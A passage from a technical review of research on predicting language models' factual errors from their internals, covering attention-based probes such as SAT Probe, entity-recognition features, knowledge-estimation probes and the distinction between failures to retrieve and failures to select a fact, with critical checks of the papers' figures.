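| Basketball player's birth year | 18%, 22%, 66% | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 13%, 18%, 38% | 0.79 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 0.83 |
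| Film's director | 58%, 71%, 86% | 0.80 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.75 |
| Song's performer | 22%, 24%, 44% | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
| Organisation's headquarters | 61%, 64%, 66% | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Person's mother tongue | 48%, 46%, 46% | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.80 | 0.98 / 0.82 |
| Person's citizenship | 63%, 60%, 69% | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.58 |

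Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe SAT Probe and confidence as comparable predictors, with confidence slightly ahead. Their plain averages over the 21 results are close, at 0.81 for SAT Probe and 0.80 for confidence. But confidence scores higher in 14 of the 21 comparisons and ties in one, and the six where SAT Probe scores higher all involve mother tongue or citizenship. Without those two relations, SAT Probe averages 0.79 and confidence 0.84.

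The gap matters to anyone who uses the scores to decide which answers to trust. Among Llama-2 7B's film answers, 15% of the fifth that SAT Probe rated highest were wrong, compared with 4% of the fifth that confidence rated highest. For birth years at 70B, the error rates were 6% for SAT Probe and 1% for confidence. SAT Probe did better on citizenship at 7B, with an error rate of 19% against 29% for confidence.

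Still, SAT Probe gets this close using only attention weights on a few tokens, without the model's output probabilities or running representations. This is notable because training adjusts a model specifically to predict the next token, so its output probabilities should contain a good deal of information about whether that token is right.

Attention to the subject also disagrees with the model's confidence often enough to be useful alongside it. Sometimes the model is confident but barely attends to the subject, and its answer is wrong. The reverse also happens, and the disagreement grows with model size. A combined predictor, which adds confidence to the probe's inputs, matched or beat both attention alone and confidence alone in 18 of 21 comparisons. It improved most on questions about headquarters, where it scored 0.84 for the 7B model, against 0.75 for attention and 0.77 for confidence.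 Adding attention did not help on birth years and songs, where confidence was already a strong predictor.

On citizenship at 70B, the combined predictor scored 0.70, well below the 0.78 of attention alone. This is odd, because adding a single input shouldn't lower the score so much. The fit may be fragile with 5,120 attention inputs and fewer than 958 training questions, and SAT Probe's advantage depends on the small CounterFact datasets.

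### Weights against contributions

An attention weight can be high even when little information moves, so contributions seem like the better input to the probe in principle. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried both and write in their appendix that weights perform better. Their results support this for two-constraint questions, where weights do better in 7 of 9 comparisons, but not for one-constraint questions, where contributions score higher in 8 of 21 comparisons, lower in 2 and the same in 11. The largest lead for contributions is on citizenship with the 7B model, at 0.76 against 0.71.

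The differences are mostly small, partly because of how the probe is designed. It rescales each head separately, so it can learn that a given head's weights are usually high and respond only to departures from that level. A raw total of attention weights would lack this per-head rescaling, and it would be hard to interpret in Llama models, which put so much weight on the first token. A contribution also includes the length of the transformed subject vector, which reflects how much the early layers have built up there.

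### Which constraint failed?

With two constraints in a question, SAT Probe compares better with confidence. These are the AUROCs of SAT Probe, confidence and the combined predictor, in that order, for predicting whether an answer meets both constraints:

| Question | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book by an author from a period | 0.77 / 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.83 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.76 / 0.86 |
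| Nobel laureate born in a city | 0.66 / 0.65 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.75 / 0.73 |
| Word with first and last letters | 0.63 / 0.59 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.80 |

SAT Probe scores higher than confidence in six of the nine comparisons, though both score low in several. Combining the two helps more here than it did on one-constraint questions.

SAT Probe's more distinctive benefit is that it scores each constraint separately, which confidence can't do. Llama-2 7B met the first-letter condition 93% of the time but the last-letter condition only 23%. SAT Probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.85 for the first letter and 0.62 for the last. For books, it reached 0.84 on the author and 0.71 on the publication date. A user could learn from such scores that the author is probably right and the date needs checking.

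The lowest of these results are weaker than any for one-constraint questions, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the two sets comparable. The AUROCs here range from 0.60 to 0.93 across all models and constraints, while none falls below 0.70 on one-constraint questions.

The success rates reported for whole questions also look wrong. For Nobel laureates, the paper lists 12% of Llama-2 7B's answers as meeting both constraints but only 6% as meeting the birthplace constraint, which is impossible if both figures describe the same answers. The error rate of a baseline that gives every answer the same score implies that about 5% of the answers met both constraints. That would be about 65 correct answers to 1,290 prompts, so the AUROCs for this dataset are based on very few correct answers.

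Grading also links the two constraints, which the product rule treats as independent. When the model names a book that the researchers can't find on Wikidata, they count both the author and the date as wrong. This dependence affects the probabilities more than the AUROC.

### Stopping halfway

A model's layers run in order, so a detector that uses only early and middle layers could stop a run before it finishes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained SAT Probe using only the attention weights up to a chosen layer, and tried several cutoffs. On most datasets, the probe predicted errors in the 7B and 13B models about as well from the first half of the layers as from all of them. For the 70B model, leaving out the later layers reduced performance slightly.

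This is consistent with the earlier finding that information about the subject reaches the last position mainly in the middle and upper layers, and that much of this transfer is under way halfway through the layers. It is also consistent with the early heads responding to how familiar the name is.

The researchers report saving 50% of computing time, but only on the questions that the system abandons. If it abandoned the lowest-scoring fifth of all questions halfway through, it would save about a tenth of the total. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the error rate in that fifth. For birth years at 7B, 95% of the lowest-scoring answers were wrong when the probe used all layers, so few right answers would be lost. For films at 70B, only 34% were wrong, so abandoning those questions would discard about two right answers for every wrong one. The researchers suggest passing them to a larger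 model instead, which would avoid that loss but take more computation.

### One probe for every relation

Users ask about far more than seven relations, so training a new probe for each one is impractical. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore trained one probe on half of all the one-constraint questions and tested it separately on the other half of each dataset. They report that the shared probe performed slightly differently from the individual probes but still better than popularity.

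This is accurate at 7B, where the shared probe's AUROC is on average 0.01 below that of the individual probes. The average loss grows to 0.03 at 13B and 0.06 at 70B, where the score for songs drops from 0.79 to 0.69. The claim about popularity also fails in one case, football teams at 70B, where the shared probe scores 0.71 and the number of site links scores 0.76.

Some loss is unsurprising, because the attention heads that matter differ between relations. Questions about players, teams and films also make up 86% of the one-constraint questions, so a probe trained on the mixture will mostly fit those.

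The experiment doesn't show how well the probe would do on a relation it wasn't trained on, because its training data included all seven. A fairer test of a general detector would train the probe on six relations and test it on the one left out, such as mother tongue.

### What else could the probe be reading?

Popularity is the most obvious alternative explanation for the link between attention and errors, since attention to a name can predict how popular the subject is. SAT Probe's individual versions predicted errors better than popularity, measured by the count of site links, in all 12 comparisons that included both, though the margin ranged from 0.18 for films to 0.01 for football teams, both at 70B.

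This doesn't rule out popularity, because site links are a poor measure of how much text a model was trained on about someone as a basketball player. The dataset includes the singer R. Kelly, who is in the same popularity band as Kareem Abdul-Jabbar. Among football teams, FK Džiugas Telšiai of Lithuania is in the same band as Nottingham Forest. Attention could predict errors better than site links only because it measures familiarity better. To test this, one could compare right and wrong answers about equally familiar subjects, or across several questions about the same subject. The Wikidata datasets don't allow the second comparison, because each contains only one kind of question about each player, team, film or song.

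A probe could also learn to recognise types of question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, distinguish information about the model, such as whether it has learned a fact, from information about the question that would be the same for any model. They found that on ParaRel, a collection of simple facts, Llama-3-8B's accuracy in many domains was close to either 0% or 100%. A detector can do well on such data by identifying the domain. Their remedy is to estimate how much of a detector's performance comes from the question alone and subtract it:

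share due to the model ≈ performance with all information − performance with question information only

SAT Probe partly avoids this problem because each AUROC compares answers within a single relation, so the probe can't score higher just by distinguishing easy film questions from harder football questions. But the subjects within a relation also differ in type. If a model tends to give the right citizenship for people with French names and the wrong one for people with Egyptian names, a probe that responds to the type of name will predict errors without detecting any failure of recall.

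The accuracy figures for citizenship and mother tongue make it a serious possibility that the probe recognises questions that are hard to get right whatever the model knows. Larger models know much more on the four Wikidata relations, and accuracy on birth years rises from 18% to 66%. But accuracy on mother tongue is 48% at 7B and 46% at 70B, even though a model ten times as large should know the native languages of more people. This suggests that many of the errors have another cause, such as the wording of the questions or the labels. A probe that learned to recognise the affected questions could reach 0.98. Testing this conjecture would require reading the wrong answers one by one.

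Citizenship has another weakness as a test, because a model can often guess the answer from how a person's name looks. Cheang and colleagues excluded the relation from their dataset for this reason. A detector of weak recall should work less well where guesses often succeed, but SAT Probe scored 0.71 to 0.78 on citizenship, so it may have been detecting something else.

### Labels and constraint tokens

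Yuksekgonul and colleagues grade strictly, by checking whether the model's answer begins with exactly the same tokens as the stored one. "The Netherlands" would be marked wrong if the stored answer were "Netherlands". They acknowledge that this adds noise, and they chose relations whose answers people usually write the same way. Years are nearly ideal in this respect, but citizenship is less so.

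Incomplete labels can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so the answer "mathematics" would be graded as an error. The same can happen when a person holds two citizenships and the dataset lists only one. These grading errors add noise to the results, and if they cluster around certain kinds of subject, the detector learns to predict them, which raises its measured performance.

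For books and Nobel laureates, many answers could be right, so the researchers could not use exact match. Instead, they looked up the model's answer on Wikidata and asked GPT-3.5 whether the required author or date appeared in the entry. This method allows for differences in wording but depends on Wikidata's coverage and GPT-3.5's reliability.

SAT Probe also requires knowing in advance which tokens name the constraints. This was easy in the experiments because the researchers had inserted the names into fixed templates. Real questions can refer to a subject as "she" or "the film we talked about", or spread a condition over a whole sentence. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave automatic constraint extraction to future work, and errors in extraction would add to the probe's own errors.

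### Later comparisons

Many later detectors use the whole pattern of attention, so they don't need constraint tokens. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) treats each head's attention as a graph that links tokens. It predicts errors with a logistic regression on the few largest eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses scores for how strongly tokens act as attention sinks, which are positions that collect a lot of attention whatever the text is about. This method, SinkProbe, beat the spectral one and other attention-based detectors in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, which included mathematical reasoning as well as question answering. This suggests that attention contains signs of error unrelated to recalling a subject, since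 a mathematics problem may not have a subject.

*Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) reports that attention differs between right and wrong answers only for the two tokens just before the current one, with almost no difference for earlier tokens, which usually include the subject named in the question. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding and SAT Probe's can both be true, because the paper groups tokens by their distance from the current position. The subject's distance varies from question to question and grows as the answer gets longer, so averaging at a fixed distance would blur a difference in attention to the subject.

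Detectors that use hidden states, the model's intermediate representations, have generally done better than those that use attention. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares the two directly, although it uses LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about pictures. A small neural network trained on the attention patterns of all 32 layers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.725, while a probe on the hidden state of the best layer reached 0.956. A linear probe on the last layer reached only 0.620, so the advantage of hidden states depended on the choice of layer.

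*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap for text. Its attention measure is entropy, which is high when the last token spreads its attention evenly and low when it concentrates on a few positions. On HaluEval-QA, a benchmark that supplies a passage containing the evidence, this measure classified 80–86% of answers correctly. The result did not carry over to datasets without such a passage, where the model must rely on what it has learned. This shows that the usefulness of an attention signal can depend heavily on the kind of task, though it doesn't test SAT Probe, because entropy doesn't measure which tokens receive the attention.

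Hidden states have the advantage because, unlike an attention weight, the hidden state at the last position includes the information received through attention, along with everything the MLPs have added. But this also makes a hidden-state detector's success harder to interpret, since the detector could be using any of that information.

Other researchers have applied parts of the method to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system retrieves text from a database and adds it to the prompt. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) uses the attention contribution to compare how much a model relies on the retrieved text and on its stored knowledge. *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (2024) adapts SAT Probe to detect prompts that someone has altered to make the search return the wrong passages. A simpler probe on the last layer's activations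 detected these prompts about as well with far fewer parameters.

Cheang and colleagues ran the closest re-test of SAT Probe on factual errors. They trained a probe on the attention weights from the last token to the subject's tokens across all layers, using Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B. Their questions asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Each has one checkable answer that is hard to guess, which removes some of the doubts about citizenship questions. They used 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers for training, and 200 of each for testing.

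On a mixture of associated and unassociated errors in Llama-3-8B, the detectors in this comparison reached AUROCs of about 0.8. That is close to what SAT Probe achieved on birth years in Llama-2, so the signal carries over to a newer model and to different relations. The detectors reached about 0.9 when all the errors were unassociated, but the attention probe did little better than chance on associated errors alone.

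Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, gave each model only a subject's name in a neutral sentence and predicted what share of questions about that subject it would answer correctly. Predictions from a probe on the final attention layer's output at the subject's last token correlated with actual accuracy at 0.50 to 0.63, depending on the model. This output is a vector of the information the token receives, so the experiment doesn't test the attention weights that SAT Probe uses. A probe on the hidden state at the same token did better in every model, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.68. Page views had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.32.

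## Can the subject's representation show that the model knows too little?

Weak attention to a subject is a sign of missing knowledge that appears late in the model's computation. If the early layers add almost no information to Brenda Johnston's name, the vector at its last token should already differ from the one at "Obama" before any attention head extracts a birthplace from it. A detector that uses this vector can give a score before the model starts its answer.

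Detectors of this kind separate familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones very well. They are much worse at finding wrong answers about familiar subjects, partly because they give every question about a subject the same or nearly the same score.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024; published at ICLR 2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for signs that Gemma 2 2B and 9B recognize a subject, and repeated the work in Llama 3.1 8B. They took 34,734 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for several attributes of each, such as a player's birthplace or a song's album. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

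The researchers acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model can guess a city's country from its name, and it can know a film well but fail on the attributes they chose. Leaving out the in-between subjects also makes the two groups easier to tell apart than subjects in ordinary use would be.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to split the vector at the subject's last token into features, and gave each feature a separation score:

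separation score = share of known subjects on which it fires − share of unknown subjects on which it fires

A feature that fires on 85% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.80. For features that mark unknown subjects, the score is the rate on unknown subjects minus the rate on known ones.

A feature could score highly by responding only to famous basketball players. To avoid selecting such features, Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature separately on the four types of subject and ranked the features by their lowest score. They also dropped any feature that fired on more than 2% of random tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the best "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

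Separation scores in Gemma 2 2B rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), linear probes best separated real subjects from invented ones at a similar depth, just before the middle of the model. Both results fit the standard account of recall, in which the model enriches the subject's representation before it extracts the attribute.

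As a further check, the researchers ran the features on 283 titles of songs released after the models' training cutoff:

| Share of new songs on which it fires | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| "Unknown" feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. But in the two Gemma models, the "unknown" feature does not activate on almost half of the songs. Some new songs share a title with an older one, which may explain some of these failures. Even so, a detector that relied on this feature alone would miss many unfamiliar subjects.

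The features might also just track how predictable a name's tokens are, since a model can often guess the end of a famous film title from its beginning. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between a feature's activation and how predictable the token was (0.067 for the "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a feature that fires on only 0.6% of tokens can't correlate strongly with most variables. If the feature were either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it fires on are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest.

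### How recognition affects attention

Ferrando and colleagues also found a link between these features and attention to the subject. They located the extraction heads by patching activations from prompts about known subjects into prompts about unknown ones. Two heads in Gemma 2 2B mattered for all four types of subject. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and the other promotes "NBA". Both heads attend much more to known subjects than to unknown ones, which agrees with the pattern that SAT Probe relies on.

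To test whether the features cause this difference, the researchers added a multiple α of a feature's direction f to the vector at the subject's last token:

x(new) = x + α f

With W_K as a head's learned key matrix, and leaving out a rescaling step, the attention score from the last position i changes by

change in score = α × q(i) · (f W_K) / √d

If this product is negative, adding the feature lowers the head's attention to the subject. Adding the "unknown" feature did lower attention, even for subjects the model knew, and adding the "known" feature to unknown subjects raised it.

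The researchers compared each effect with the effect of ten random features, added at the same layer and strength on 100 prompts. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the recognition feature had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction:

| Model | "Known" feature raises attention | "Unknown" feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
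| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best "unknown" feature passed nine of the ten comparisons, while the best passed only one. So the effect appears in all three models, but the feature that best marks unknown subjects isn't always the one that reduces attention.

Unlike the earlier correlations, this experiment gives causal evidence that information in the subject's vector helps determine how much attention the subject receives. Weak attention can therefore result from failed recognition. The experiment doesn't show that weak attention causes wrong answers, because it measured attention and not accuracy. The same features also affect whether a model answers at all. Adding the "unknown" feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 test questions.

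### Estimating how much a model knows

Recognition is a matter of degree, and Gottesman and Geva tried to measure the degree. Their probe, KEEN, averages the rescaled vectors at the subject's last token over three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model, and computes

score(subject) = σ(w · average vector)

They trained it to match the share of questions about each subject that the model answered correctly. The data covered 3,472 subjects with about five questions each. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 67% of the questions about George Washington correctly, so the target for Washington was 0.67.

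KEEN's scores correlate with accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, so a linear fit to them explains 34–46% of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Some of the remaining variation is noise in the measured accuracy. If a model's true accuracy on a subject is 50%, its measured accuracy on five questions will typically be off by about 22 percentage points.

The score also predicts the accuracy of longer texts. Gottesman and Geva trained a version of KEEN on biographies that the models had written, and its scores correlated at 0.66 to 0.77 with the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. The version trained on short questions reached 0.60 to 0.62 on the same biographies, although the two datasets shared only one subject. So the probe measures something more general than success on one set of questions.

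Fame may explain part of that. Raw page views were a poor predictor, but a few extremely famous subjects have far more views than everyone else, which weakens a linear correlation. With the logarithm of the views, the correlation for popularity reached 0.65 on Vicuna 13B's biographies, close to KEEN's 0.66. KEEN did better in the other comparisons.

The probe may also respond to the type of subject. In a variant that reads the vectors through the logit lens, words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the predicted accuracy. Charlton Athletic and AC Milan both score highly on "Players", and Pythia 12B answered 60% and 75% of the questions about them correctly, compared with an average of 35%. A probe could predict this above-average accuracy if it had learned only that the model does well on football clubs.

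A fine-tuning experiment clarifies what the KEEN score measures. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time. Across the 20 subjects they used, accuracy rose by an average of 0.16 and the score by 0.18. But the training also made the model less accurate on other subjects. For 85 of these, chosen because their scores had not fallen with accuracy, accuracy dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 while the average score rose from 0.46 to 0.49.

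For these 85, the researchers took the subject's vectors from an intermediate layer of the fine-tuned model and inserted them near the end, skipping the layers in between. This brought accuracy back to within 0.01 of its original level on average. The information was still in the subject's representation, but the later layers were preventing the model from using it. KEEN therefore estimates what the representation contains, which can be much more than the model recalls.

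### Familiar names with missing facts

A familiar name can also switch off a mechanism that would have prevented a wrong answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a method that traces how features raise or lower one another's activation on a single prompt.

In this model, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default in conversations with a user, and "known subject" features suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features strongly enough, and the model replies that it can't find a record of him. The name Michael Jordan activates the "known subject" features, and the model answers "Basketball". When Anthropic's researchers activated the "known subject" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random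 sport.

They then asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. The model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined to name one. Several of the "known" features were active on the Karpathy prompt, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline there too. Recognising the name was apparently enough to make the model answer.

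Anthropic treats this as a fact the model didn't know, although the model may have stored the title of a real Karpathy paper and failed to retrieve it. The "known" features were weaker than for Jordan, so a detector that measured their strength might have caught this error, but one example isn't enough to establish this. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't produce a refusal. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

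*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured the gap between familiarity and accuracy in four Polish models, using athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each group had 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented subjects, and the prompts asked who or what each was. One detector, which needs no labelled examples, measured how far activity in an MLP concentrates on a few neurons. It and a closely related measure separated famous subjects from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and famous subjects from real but obscure ones with 0.96 to 1.00. The samples are small and Brzezinka chose the best layer each time, but the same procedure on shuffled labels rarely exceeded 0.74.

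For the 42 famous athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers from each model and counted the athletes for whom all five were correct:

| Model size | All correct, strict grading | All correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

Strict grading made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit, so the lenient column is probably fairer. Small models often identified the athlete correctly but then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. So the smallest model could distinguish famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it gave consistently correct answers about only 6 of the 42.

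Within the famous group, telling right answers from wrong ones was much harder. A linear probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but results varied with the model and the grading threshold, and one probe scored below the threshold set by shuffled labels. Brzezinka regards the 0.93 as suggestive, which is reasonable given the sample of 42 subjects.

A clear internal signal doesn't guarantee cautious answers either. The Bielik models gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, and refused only twice. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of made-up names. That experiment tested only what the models wrote, so their internal representations may still have marked the names as unfamiliar.

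### The same score for every question

The prompts "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" differ only after the name, so the vector at "Obama" is identical in both at every layer. A detector that reads only this vector must give both prompts the same score, just as a popularity count does. The vector could differ if the relation came first, as in "The birthplace of Barack Obama is", but KEEN rules this out by placing every name in the same neutral sentence.

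Gottesman and Geva acknowledge that their probe might estimate that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true, but it can't show whether the model knows which military academy he attended. The probe therefore can't detect the false "Chicago". That answer is an associated error, and Cheang and colleagues found that information about the subject reaches the last position strongly in such errors, as it does in right answers.

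A subject-level detector can still achieve a good AUROC, even though it can't rank two answers about the same subject. Suppose half of all questions concern famous subjects, on which a model is right 80% of the time, and half concern obscure subjects, on which it is right 20% of the time. Suppose also that the detector scores each subject by the model's exact accuracy on it. Then 80% of right answers are about famous subjects, and 80% of wrong answers are about obscure ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer scores higher 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time, and the two tie 32% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.80. However, the 20% of wrong answers that are about famous subjects get the detector's top score.

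Models often recall some of a subject's attributes and miss others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B did this for 1,865 of 3,669 subjects (51%). They criticise labels such as those of Ferrando and colleagues for hiding these cases. The criticism is fair because Ferrando and colleagues used up to six attributes for a film, and could label a film "known" even if the model got four of them wrong.

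Telling apart questions about the same subject requires activations that also reflect the relation, such as those at the last position of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues searched there in an older chat model, Gemma 2B, for features whose average activation differed most between right and wrong answers, relative to its variation. The best feature predicted errors about films, cities and songs with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is unknown, such as the cause of a fire. Its score is modest, since Llama-2 7B's confidence did better for six of seven relations, though on different questions.

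Tamoyan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last position of prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is" and reached an AUROC of about 0.90 with both sizes of Gemma 2. They counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens ranked in the model's top 500 than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and didn't grade the answers the models gave. An answer ranked 300th would therefore count as known, although the model would say something else. This makes the task behind the 0.90 easier than predicting errors, and the 51% depends on the same loose definition.

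The probe was also sensitive to context. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 65% when Tamoyan and colleagues put other facts about the same subject before the prompt. This matters in practice because a conversation about someone usually mentions several facts about them.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, predicted whether a model's answer would be right. They applied linear probes to the model's activations after the question and before the first token of the answer, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence.

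However, a probe trained on one kind of question may fail on another. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma 2 to recognise whether a passage contained the answer to a question. A linear probe was about 90% accurate on similar questions but did badly at telling whether the model could know a named person's age. Some sparse autoencoder features worked on both tasks, but selecting features by their performance on the first task often missed those that worked well on the second. The model may represent missing information in a passage differently from missing knowledge about a person, so a detector needs to be trained on questions like those it will be used on.

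## When an answer is wrong, did the model fail to retrieve the fact or fail to select it?

A model that has stored many facts about Obama can still get his birthplace wrong, either because it never stored that fact or because it stored it but answers with another city. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) separate these cases in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. In an enrichment failure, the right attribute is never strongly present in the subject's representation. In an extraction failure, it is present, but the later layers select a different answer.

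Failures to retrieve a fact and failures to select it differ inside the model and in some outward signs. But the test that separates them requires the true answer, so it can't be used to detect errors, only to explain them. The distinction between the two is also not a sharp one.

### Sorting errors by the rank of the true answer

Yu and colleagues built about 80,000 prompts from ParaRel, using only relations that give each subject a single answer, such as a person's native language or a company's headquarters. They ran the prompts through the chat version of Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. They took the most probable next token that was a capitalised word as the model's answer, and dropped prompts with no capitalised word among the model's top 50 tokens. This left 50,682 prompts for Llama-2, which answered 50% of them correctly, 41,387 for Pythia (25% correct) and 32,477 for GPT-J (27%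 correct).

To sort the wrong answers, the researchers applied the logit lens to what each MLP adds at the subject's last token. They ranked the whole vocabulary at every layer and kept the best rank that the true answer reached:

best rank = min over layers of rank(true answer in the MLP output at the subject)

An error is an extraction failure if the best rank is within the top 1% of the vocabulary, and an enrichment failure otherwise. This cutoff is rank 320 for Llama-2 and rank 502 for the other two models. For the vast majority of questions the models answered correctly, the true answer ranked within the cutoff at one or more layers.

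One of the enrichment failures listed for Llama-2 is "Korrespodent is formed in", about a Ukrainian magazine whose name the paper misspells. The model answers "April". Suppose "Ukraine" ranked no higher than 640th at any layer (the ranks in these two examples are invented). That is outside the top 320, so the early layers apparently didn't supply it.

Llama-2 also completes "Darrell Nulisch originates from" with "Chicago", but Nulisch, a blues singer, is from Dallas. Yu and colleagues classify this error as an extraction failure, so "Dallas" must have ranked 320th or better in at least one layer. The error would still be an extraction failure if "Dallas" ranked 150th at layer 18 and below 5,000th at every other layer.

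By this rule, most of the errors by Llama-2 and Pythia are extraction failures, and most of GPT-J's are enrichment failures.

### Early MLPs and late attention

The researchers then averaged the true answer's score at each layer, separately for correct responses, extraction failures and enrichment failures. In correct responses and extraction failures, the early and middle MLPs added a significant amount of information about the true answer. In enrichment failures, they added much less. This contrast partly follows from the sorting rule, which assigns errors to the two groups by how highly these same MLP outputs rank the true answer.

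For attention, they used a relative score at the last position:

score = attention output · (u(true answer) − average u of the other attributes)

Here u is again the output layer's vector for a word, and the other attributes are the 100 words that the MLPs promote most at the subject. The score is high when attention promotes the true answer more than other words linked to the subject. It was high for right answers and low for both extraction and enrichment failures, so a low score doesn't show which failure occurred. Yu and colleagues explain that attention can't extract an attribute that the early layers didn't supply.

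An earlier version of the paper, posted in March 2024 as *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*, also tracked a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, through training. The early MLPs learned to supply the true answer at about the same pace for questions the finished model got right and for those where it made selection errors. The upper attention layers learned to favour the true answer only for questions the finished model got right, and only after the early MLPs had matured. This fits the idea that retrieval and selection are two steps that can fail separately.

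### Restoring one vector at a time

To test whether these components cause the errors, Yu and colleagues used a form of activation patching with three runs. They measured each run by the log ratio between the wrong answer and the true one:

log ratio = log (probability of wrong answer / probability of true answer)

1. They ran the prompt normally and stored the internal vectors.
2. They added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the noise samples that moved the model towards the true answer.
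3. They repeated the noisy run but restored one vector from the first run, to see how much of the wrong answer's lead came back.

Suppose the log ratio is 3 in the first run, 0.5 with noise, and 1.7 after the researchers restore one MLP output. That MLP output has an effect of 1.2.

The largest effects came from early MLPs at the subject's last token for enrichment failures, and mostly from upper attention layers at the last position for extraction failures. This result was circular in the first version of the paper because the researchers had sorted the errors by these same effects. The published version sorts them with the logit lens instead, so the patching is a separate test, and the two methods broadly agree.

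The details are harder to trust. According to the published version (Findings of EMNLP 2024), the researchers kept noise samples with a log ratio below 1 because such noise makes the true answer more probable than the wrong one. But that is true only when the log ratio is below 0. At a log ratio of 1, the wrong answer is still 2.7 times as probable. The researchers may have meant a plain ratio below 1, which would be correct.

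The appendix uses a looser criterion, under which the noise only had to lower the log ratio. It reports that such noise reduced the average from 11.7 to 2.3, which still leaves the wrong answer about ten times as probable as the true one. These figures also appear in the first version, so the appendix may describe the older experiment. The main text and the appendix also give different noise strengths.

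The formula for the effect contains another slip, because it subtracts the log ratio of the first run. Restoring one vector usually recovers only part of the wrong answer's lead, so this difference would normally be negative, yet the scales of the published plots start at zero. The paper's first version subtracts the log ratio of the noisy run, which fits both the plots and the description.

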